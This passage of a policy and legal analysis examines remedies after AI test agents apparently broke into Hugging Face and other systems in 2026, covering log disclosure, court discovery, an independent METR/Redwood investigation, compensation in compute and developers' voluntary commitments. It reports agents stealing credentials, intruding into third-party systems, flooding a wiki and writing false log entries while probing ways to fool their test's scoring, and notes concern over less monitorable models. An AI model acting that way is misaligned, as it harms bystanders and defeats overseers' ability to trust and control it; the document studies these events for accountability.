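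| An independent investigator | Learning what went wrong and checking the developer's account | Full logs, plus the test's settings and staff records | Within weeks |
| The public | Learning | Edited logs, without secrets or personal details | After the victims have made repairs |

A victim sees only the activity on its own systems, while the developer, as Ticong notes, holds the fuller record. Suppose a company has 5,000 keys that agents may have seen, and replacing each one costs $50 in staff time. Replacing them all would cost $250,000. If the developer's logs show that the agents took only 200, the company could replace just those for $10,000 and save $240,000.

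This works only if the logs are complete. If missing one stolen key would cost the company $5 million, the smaller clean-up is worthwhile only when the chance of missing one is below 4.8%. Outside investigators found that most of the agents' records from July were missing a small amount of activity, and that about 7% contained some false entries, which agents had created while testing ways to fool the test's scoring. A company with valuable systems should probably still replace every key, and use the logs for other decisions, such as which customers to warn.

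A claimant can use the logs to prove that the agents belonged to the developer and to show what the agents did. American courts would probably not exclude the logs as hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers statements by people. In *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court admitted map coordinates that a computer program had generated, because no person had asserted them. The claimant would still have to show that the logs were accurate, and a defendant could point to the false entries.

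Whether OpenAI was careless depends largely on what its staff saw in May and June, which is more likely to be recorded in alerts, emails and meeting notes than in the agents' logs. Publishing every agent log would satisfy Delangue's request, but someone suing OpenAI for negligence would still lack some of the most important evidence.

Researchers mostly want to know why the agents acted as they did, so they need the agents' written reasoning but not the server names. That reasoning may become less useful. Senator Blumenthal's office wrote to OpenAI in September that the company had described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers feared technical changes would make such investigations harder.

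### Getting the logs through a court

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In California's courts, a claimant can usually demand documents starting ten days after serving the lawsuit, and the defendant normally has 30 days to respond. The demand can cover staff messages as well as agents' logs.

Federal courts also require the demand to be proportionate to the case. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had used AI to examine over 7 billion logs by early August. A judge would not order a search that large for a volunteer's $1,000 claim, but might order OpenAI to extract the records that mention the volunteer's website.

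Hugging Face cannot use discovery unless it sues. California lets someone who expects a lawsuit ask a court to preserve evidence, but they can't use that procedure to find out whether they have a claim or whom to sue. English courts can order disclosure between likely opponents before a case starts, although the person asking usually pays for it. Foreign victims can also use section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets a federal court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case, even one the applicant is still seriously preparing. Services Australia could therefore ask a court in San Francisco for the Medicare agent's logs without first suing OpenAI in America.

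A developer must also keep relevant evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A California appeal court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v Superior Court* (2023) that "reasonably foreseeable" means probable, not merely possible. If a company destroys electronic records after that point, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

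Some evidence from before July is already gone. OpenAI says that rebuilding the service that failed on 4 July had the side effect of clearing the agents' first message board. If that is right, a court would probably not penalise the company, because it was making a repair and nobody had yet threatened to sue. Still, researchers lost part of the best record of how the agents began to cooperate.

A minimum storage period would prevent some of these losses without anyone having to predict a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that rule would not cover most agents. Six months would have been long enough in the Medicare case, which OpenAI documented less than two months after the agent got in.

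Europe's new product liability directive goes further by letting a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could spare a claimant from interpreting millions of lines of agents' reasoning.

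If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because the technology is complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules would not help Hugging Face, because companies have no claim under the directive.

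### What the logs could expose

Agents' logs from an intrusion contain passwords and descriptions of security flaws. Publishing them unedited could help other attackers, but Ticong argues that researchers don't need working passwords or detailed instructions to examine how the agents behaved. Most of the danger passes once the victims have made repairs, so waiting until then is safer than relying on perfect editing.

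AI would have to do most of the editing because the logs are so long. Many of the July logs run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If 1,300 logs averaged 3 million tokens each, they would total about 2.9 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 195,000 hours to read them, roughly a century of full-time work. If the logs contained 10,000 secrets and the AI missed 1%, 100 would remain in the published version.

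Privacy is a different problem because the secrets belong to several people. Hugging Face can agree to publish what agents saw on its own servers, but it can't agree for the 14 users whose credentials the agents found, Modal's customer, or the account holder at the storage service. Courts have handled larger privacy problems by having names removed and limiting who may read the records. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by news publishers ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identifying details removed.

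OpenAI also has commercial secrets to protect. Competitors could train their models on the written reasoning, and the logs may reveal how OpenAI trained or tested its models. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v Superior Court* (1992), a California appeal court refused to make a tyre company reveal its rubber formulas to people injured in an accident, because they hadn't shown that they needed the formulas to prove their case. A bystander could much more easily show that they need the record of what an agent did on the bystander's server. That record also reveals much less about how the developer built the model.

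These objections are good reasons to edit the logs before releasing them publicly, but weaker reasons to withhold them from the victim, which already knows some of the secrets and can promise to keep the rest confidential.

### How air-accident investigators share evidence

Aviation has dealt with similar conflicts for decades. Under the international rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible.

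In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony. The manufacturer and the airline help with the technical work, but the Board writes the conclusions. People representing claimants or insurers cannot take part. A claimant may not use the Board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although its staff's factual reports are generally allowed.

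The rules for cockpit voice recordings suggest a way to handle agents' logs. The Board is not allowed to publish the recording, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. If that transcript is not enough for a fair trial, a judge can let the claimant hear the recording in confidence. For an AI incident, investigators would read the full logs, the public would get an edited version, and a claimant could ask a judge to see more of the logs.

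Keeping the investigators' conclusions out of court would also reduce the concern that developers will hide problems for fear of being sued. The rule should not cover the logs themselves, because a bystander harmed by an agent may have no evidence except the developer's records, whereas a plane crash victim can hire an engineer to examine the wreckage.

No public body does this for AI. Common Dreams reports that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal agency that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI had done so with the company's consent.

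### The METR and Redwood investigation

That consent led to an investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It gave outsiders far more information than a press release would, but far less power than the NTSB has. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and they used roughly $400,000 of credits. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 agent logs, which OpenAI said were unredacted. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack,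 which OpenAI had shut down after the incident.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three things that a bystander preparing a claim would want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

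The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The data did not cover the first message boards in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Fortune reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

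OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe the gap. They reported no such removal. Their discussion of the models described one redaction, about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which is normal between co-authors but less comfortable when one party is investigating the other.

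Even so, the investigation improved the public account of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring, not to steal answers, so hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed their motive.

The investigators learned much more when they got better data. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. They began with about 285 logs that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 logs, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised the report substantially after each return visit. A two-day investigation would have produced a less detailed and probably less accurate report, so the length of access should not depend on the developer's goodwill.

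The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search it. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that some had misled them. An investigator with a larger budget could repeat the analysis with another company's model and compare the results.

The investigation was mainly useful for learning. It came out six weeks after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, so it did little to help victims clean up. Its scope also excluded much of what a claimant has to prove. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving, so somebody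 would have to decide which are serious enough for such an investigation.

### Three ways to measure $100 million

Delangue's request for compute is harder to justify than his request for logs, mainly because of the amount. A court or negotiator could compare that amount with what the victim lost, what the developer gained, or what better defences would cost the public.

Hugging Face has not published the cost of its clean-up, but the size of its staff suggests an upper range. If 200 people cost an average of $300,000 a year each, a month of everyone's time would cost $5 million. Outside specialists might add another $3 million. Even if the loss were that high, $100 million would be more than 12 times as much. It is also close to a year's revenue, since the investment firm a16z says Hugging Face has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

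The break-in doesn't seem to have reduced the company's value either. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by the chip maker Nvidia. *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (Nusca, 2026) reports a price of $12.9 billion. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, and it later turned down an investment that would have valued it at $7 billion. The price might have been higher without the break-in, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

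OpenAI's gain is an even weaker basis for the figure. In the earlier monitoring example, leaving the monitor out saves $400,000 a year, so $100 million would equal 250 years of savings.

The cost of better defence comes closest. After the incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a world in which defenders could spend ten times as much compute on securing software (Fortune, 2026). If a thorough check of one widely used software package took $2,000 of compute, checking 50,000 packages would cost $100 million.

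But this example doesn't show that OpenAI should pay the full cost. Most of those packages had nothing to do with the break-in, and attackers can use other companies' models. If OpenAI's models accounted for a fifth of the danger, its share would be $20 million. Other companies are already contributing. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an alliance of dozens of firms, led by Nvidia, that plans to develop open-source security tools. Hugging Face is a member, but OpenAI was not when the alliance launched.

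### Payments to a community

The $100 million seems to make more sense as a settlement than as compensation. In environmental cases, polluters sometimes receive a smaller penalty in return for agreeing to fund a project that benefits the affected community. A factory that polluted a river, for example, might pay to restore wetlands downstream. The project should be related to the violation, but its cost doesn't have to match any one person's loss. California lets its environmental agencies accept such projects in place of up to half of a penalty.

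Delangue's proposal has the same structure. It would benefit people exposed to similar attacks, and building cyber defences is closely related to the harm. But a regulator normally negotiates an environmental settlement, using the threat of a penalty to get a reasonable amount, while Delangue had only publicity and the possibility of a lawsuit. Federal officials have also sometimes restricted settlements that pay outsiders, most recently in 2025, partly because these settlements can divert money from victims or the government.

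The Volkswagen emissions settlement of 2016 is a useful precedent for payment in kind. After cheating on diesel emissions tests, the company had to pay $2.7 billion into a pollution-reduction fund and invest $2 billion in electric vehicle infrastructure and education over ten years. Drivers of other makes could use the chargers it built, and an independent auditor checked its spending. The investment still gave Volkswagen a large charging business, so a remedy in kind can benefit the wrongdoer even under supervision.

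### List price and real cost

A promise of $100 million in compute could cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on its compute in 2025, meaning it spent about 30 cents to provide each dollar of paid service.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical settlement, OpenAI gives researchers $100 million of credits at list price. If its margin were 70%, providing the compute would cost OpenAI $30 million. If the researchers used only 60% of the credits before they expired, the cost would fall to $18 million. If OpenAI instead promised compute that cost it $100 million to provide, the researchers would receive about $333 million of compute at list price.

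The cost to OpenAI also depends on whether it has chips to spare. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost is little more than electricity. If paying customers would have used all of them, OpenAI gives up the full $100 million in sales.

A settlement can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the number of hours and the type of chip. OpenAI said in August that it had used 3 million chip-hours to investigate the incident, which experts told Forlini was probably worth around $7 million. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 43 million chip-hours, 14 times what OpenAI had used on its investigation by then.

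### Objections to paying in compute

Researchers who received the compute would depend on the company whose agents caused the problem. OpenAI might be able to see what they were working on, or withdraw access from a project that embarrassed it. Researchers looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models would have particular reason to worry. An independent organisation could reduce these risks by distributing the compute under fixed rules.

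The gift could also promote OpenAI's products. In 2002, a federal judge rejected a proposed settlement partly for this reason. Microsoft had offered software, computers and money to poor schools to settle claims that it had overcharged customers, and the judge thought the free software could strengthen Microsoft's position in education against competitors such as Apple. Credits that work only with OpenAI's models would raise the same concern. It would be better to give researchers chip time they can use to run any model.

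Since its takeover by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, Hugging Face needs less compute from OpenAI and could afford a lawsuit. It may also be less willing to sue, because OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia's chips. Researchers on the platform still need compute, but there is now less reason for Hugging Face to distribute it.

Computing power would not help the smallest victims. DseWiki's moderator lost evenings, and credits for security research would not make up for them. If OpenAI set aside 1% of $100 million as cash, it could pay 1,000 volunteers $1,000 each. Hugging Face could ask for whatever it wanted, but a settlement on behalf of everyone OpenAI's agents harmed should compensate individuals for their losses before it funds research.

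### What OpenAI offered instead

OpenAI's main public offer to Hugging Face was a place in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work that its usual safety filters might block. OpenAI announced this on 21 July and said it was helping Hugging Face's staff use the models to improve their defences. It also helped with the forensic investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's report on the incident.

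The offer addressed a real problem, because the filters on commercial models had delayed Hugging Face's investigators. But it came after they had stopped the intrusion, so it could help only with the remaining clean-up and future attacks. It was also not limited to victims, since OpenAI invited other defenders to apply in the same announcement. The announcement did not mention free compute or any payment. If Hugging Face would have qualified anyway, it gained only quicker admission and some attention from OpenAI's engineers.

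Trusted access costs OpenAI little and could bring it a paying customer, so it is hard to count as compensation for the harm. It would be more useful if developers approved hospitals, software platforms and other likely targets in advance, so that filters would not delay their investigators during an attack.

DseWiki's volunteer moderator was deleting pages by hand while OpenAI probably had records of many of the pages its agents had created. An engineer could have used those records to write a program to delete those pages all at once. If that took five hours at $150 an hour, it would have cost OpenAI $750 and saved the moderator most of six weeks of evening work.

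## Voluntary commitments and when they bind

OpenAI decided what to offer Hugging Face only after the break-in. A published commitment would let bystanders know in advance what to expect, and they might be able to enforce it. AI developers have published many commitments about safety, but few about what they will do for outsiders their agents harm, and those few are less firm than their promises to customers.

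### What developers promise, and to whom

Developers promise to prevent harm, respond to it, or pay for it. OpenAI's main policies and terms treat customers and outsiders differently on all three kinds of promise.

| | To customers | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Security measures written into the contract | Safeguards against severe harm |
| Response | Notice "without undue delay" if a breach exposes a business customer's personal data | Notice "where appropriate" |
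| Payment | Cover for certain copyright and similar claims | None |

Most of developers' promises to outsiders are about preventing harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, and what safeguards it wants in place before release. The company uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. That framework's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Unauthorised access to a computer is not on the list, though copying private code might count as theft.

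The same framework covers incident response in a few sentences. After an incident, OpenAI will analyse whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". The company could keep that promise without contacting a victim, as long as it considered doing so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on preventing severe harm. In their 2025 versions, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the authorities if a model posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not brought under control. Neither version included a promise of notice, help or money for someone an agent had harmed.

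### Indemnities for customers

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss or liability. AI companies began offering them in 2023, when business customers worried that AI output might infringe copyright. According to the law firm Proskauer, Microsoft announced its commitment on 7 September, IBM on 28 September and Google in October. OpenAI followed in November.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a promise precise enough for a court to apply. The company covers business customers if a third party claims that the output infringes its intellectual property, unless the customer should have known that the output was infringing or had disabled the relevant safety features.

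The copyright owner benefits indirectly, because a large company backs the customer. A hotel has no such backing if a booking agent enters its private reservation system. The same terms make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf. OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers, dated May 2025, also requires them to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build with its models.

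Suppose a travel firm paid OpenAI $60,000 last year, and the hotel wins $500,000 from OpenAI over harm caused by the firm's booking agent. OpenAI could demand the whole $500,000 from the firm, because the agreement does not cap indemnities. If the hotel sued the firm instead and the firm blamed the model, OpenAI would normally owe the firm at most $60,000, because the agreement caps OpenAI's liability at what the firm paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agreement doesn't bind the hotel, so it would be wise to sue OpenAI as well as the firm.

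Developers could extend indemnities to harm done by agents. They covered copyright claims first because customers wanted that protection and could take their business elsewhere, which bystanders cannot do. Political pressure, like competition, can sometimes lead companies to make commitments. In early 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to pay enough for electricity that their data centres would not raise other people's bills, although those people had no contract with either company.

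### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI is adding rules for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In its technical report, OpenAI says the new rules will define which events staff must escalate, such as an agent getting around a third party's security controls. An intrusion into someone else's system would therefore trigger a response even if OpenAI's own systems were safe.

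The rules will also specify who can stop a test, who can approve restarting it, and who coordinates "affected-party notifications where appropriate". They respond to failures such as the decision in June to let a test continue after an alert. But "where appropriate" lets OpenAI decide whether to notify anyone, and sets no deadline. Neither the technical report nor OpenAI's summary of it contains a promise of money or help for affected parties. Jason Kwon's later promise of "immediate" incident reporting has no clear deadline either.

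OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that models are reaching the critical thresholds in that document, most of which dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to its new model, and the company doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

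Some newer commitments are statements of ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major frontier training run. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which makes it hard to say when the company would have broken its commitment.

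### The cyberdefence letter

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its reports on the break-in, a group of companies urged everyone else to strengthen their security. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, and OpenAI lists Hugging Face among them. The group warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

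OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat its defences as an emergency that takes precedence over everything except critical operations. It asks leading AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding" and practical support, and to make agents' identities traceable. Traceability would have helped DseWiki's moderator more than anything else in the letter. But the letter does not ask AI companies to compensate people their own agents harm, and TechInformed notes that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or amounts of money.

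A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its security tools, training and support for people who protect essential services. That is ten times what Clément Delangue had asked for, although the real cost depends on how OpenAI values its products. A hospital could benefit even if no rogue agent had harmed it, but the operator of a wiki flooded by agents would probably not qualify.

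LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, sees the letter as a way to shift costs onto potential victims. Lotz reports that LASST's complaint alludes to the letter when it accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

The criticism is partly right. Organisations need better defences whoever attacks them, and OpenAI can't stop criminals from using other companies' models. OpenAI has also asked for obligations on its own industry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, says governments should require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

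It is wasteful to make thousands of organisations defend themselves against agents that one developer could contain. If 50,000 organisations each spent $10,000 on better security, they would spend $500 million in total. Even if only 1% of that was needed because of agents escaping from tests, that would be $5 million spent on a danger that a $400,000 monitor could greatly reduce.

Both sides could also use the letter in court. A developer might argue that a victim who ignored this public warning was careless, which in California would reduce the victim's damages. The victim could reply that a developer that signed the letter cannot credibly call an attack by its own agents unforeseeable.

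### How a promise gains legal force

A promise to the public usually isn't a contract, because nobody has given anything in return. It can still have legal consequences in several ways.

A company may be liable if its voluntary commitment misleads people. In *Kasky v Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike, alleging that its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were false. The state's supreme court held that consumer protection law could apply to such statements even though they concerned the treatment of workers rather than the shoes themselves. A company that says it monitors every test when it does not could face a similar claim. A broken promise is harder to challenge, since the company may have meant to keep it.

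Deception claims based on voluntary commitments mainly help public authorities, such as California in its claim against OpenAI. A private claimant in California must usually have relied on the statement, and few website operators read an AI developer's safety policy before an agent visits their site.

**A statute may require a developer to keep a voluntary commitment.** SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary in California, but it promises bystanders very little.

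**Others may rely on a commitment for protection.** Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which California courts follow, someone who undertakes a service for one party that is necessary to protect a second party can be liable to the second party for doing it carelessly. Liability also requires that the carelessness increased the risk, that the harm resulted from someone's reliance on the service, or that the defendant took over a duty the first party already owed to the second.

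Suppose a developer promises the company that runs a hospital's network that it will warn the company within an hour if its agents get into the network. The company therefore cancels its own overnight monitoring. The developer then ignores an alert, the hospital's systems fail, and a patient is harmed as a result. The patient could sue the developer, even though the developer made its promise to the network company.

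Failing to deliver a promised safeguard may not be enough to create liability. In *Paz v State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was injured at a junction where a property developer had not yet installed the traffic lights it was supposed to. The state's supreme court held that the delay created no liability under section 324A, partly because it left the junction no more dangerous than before. Section 324A also applies only to physical harm, so it wouldn't cover time lost by Hugging Face's staff or a volunteer.

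**A voluntary commitment may be evidence of what reasonable care requires.** If OpenAI's staff ignored the new 30-minute rule for severe alerts and agents then damaged a bystander's systems, the bystander could use the rule to argue that OpenAI was negligent. The limits on evidence of precautions taken after a harm would not apply, because the rule would have existed beforehand. In *Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's supreme court held that an organisation's own safety rules can be evidence of what care requires.

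New York is more cautious. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a patron fell on another audience member in the dark and injured her. She sued, citing the opera house's policy for seating latecomers. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. This protects organisations that set themselves high standards, but a bystander must still prove what ordinary care required.

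**A regulator may obtain a commitment as part of an agreement.** OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's Attorney General in October 2025, when it wanted to restructure its business without the state's opposition. It agreed that its nonprofit would keep control, and that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board could require safeguards, including halting a release. OpenAI also agreed to continue taking measures to reduce AI's risks to teenagers "and others".

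Those others could include bystanders, but this clause names no measures. The power to halt a release would also have done little good in July 2026, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

A bystander probably could not enforce the agreement. In *Martinez v Socoma* (1974), companies had taken government money under contracts to train and employ residents of a poor part of Los Angeles, and allegedly failed to do so. California's supreme court would not let the residents sue on the contracts, because the government had made them for a broad public purpose and not to give each resident a claim.

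Regulators can make a broken promise expensive. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating that order. The money went to the US Treasury rather than to the users.

**A voluntary commitment may be an offer that a bystander can accept.** In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It said it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show that it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the product, caught influenza and won her £100, because the advertisement was a definite offer and she had met its conditions.

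A developer could deliberately use the same method by offering a fixed hourly rate to any operator who cleans up after the developer's agents and sends in a record of the work. An operator who knew of the offer and did both would have a good contract claim without proving that anyone was careless. This seems the most useful route for small claims, but it is available only if a developer chooses to make the offer.

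### Whether to rely on promises

Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule 37 days after connecting its agents to the break-in, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Developers also know which alerts matter and how quickly staff can stop a test, so their rules can be more practical than a statute's. And a company can pay a $1,000 claim without requiring proof of fault. Proving fault in court would cost far more than the claim is worth.

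A company can withdraw its own rule as quickly as it wrote it. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the company had changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The change may be reasonable if holding back would no longer make the public safer, but people who relied on the old promise had no say in it.

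California law places few limits on withdrawing a voluntary commitment. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. In *Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's supreme court let an employer end an open-ended promise of job security after a reasonable time, if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. A court might treat a developer's standing offer to bystanders similarly. The developer could withdraw the offer for the future, but would still have to pay for harm from work its agents had already done.

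A related problem with voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses what to reveal and when. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new OpenAI process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI introduced both this process and its regular public reports only after outside researchers had exposed the DseWiki episode.

The law can also punish the companies that promise the most. Suppose one developer's framework promises to notify victims within 72 hours, but the developer takes 90 hours. Another developer promises nothing and takes a month. Under SB 53, the first could owe up to $1 million for breaking its own rule, while the second would owe nothing. The safest promise for a company is therefore a vague one, such as to notify victims "where appropriate". The best solution would be a legal minimum for every developer, because a company would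 then gain nothing by promising less than its competitors.

### A commitment that outsiders could check

A developer that wanted to make a serious promise to bystanders could publish something like this:

1. If our agents enter, change or disrupt your systems without your agreement, or expose your information, we will tell you within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect it. This includes agents in training and tests.
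2. Within 14 days, we will give you the parts of our logs that show what the agents did to you. We will keep the full logs for three years.
3. If you send us a record of your clean-up work, we will pay you $25 an hour plus reasonable expenses, up to $5,000, within 60 days. You do not have to prove that we were at fault, and you can still sue us for any further loss.
4. An auditor we do not choose will examine a sample of our alerts and claims. Each year the auditor will publish how many incidents we found, how long we took to notify people, and how many claims we paid or refused.
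5. We will give six months' public notice before weakening these terms. The old terms will still cover anything our agents did before the change.
6. You can enforce these promises in court.

A bystander could check most of this with a calendar and a bank statement, but not whether the developer had "good reason to suspect", because only the developer sees its own alerts. The auditor would have to compare those alerts with the notices. Keeping logs for three years would cover the time limit for suing under section 502 of California's Penal Code.

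The payments would cost a large developer little. If 100 organisations each claimed the full $5,000, the total would be $500,000, roughly what OpenAI was spending every day to search its old records. A victim with larger losses, such as Hugging Face, would still have to negotiate or sue for the rest.

The developer should also put these terms in the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's Attorney General could then argue that breaking them violates the statute, even if no bystander had the time or money to go to court.
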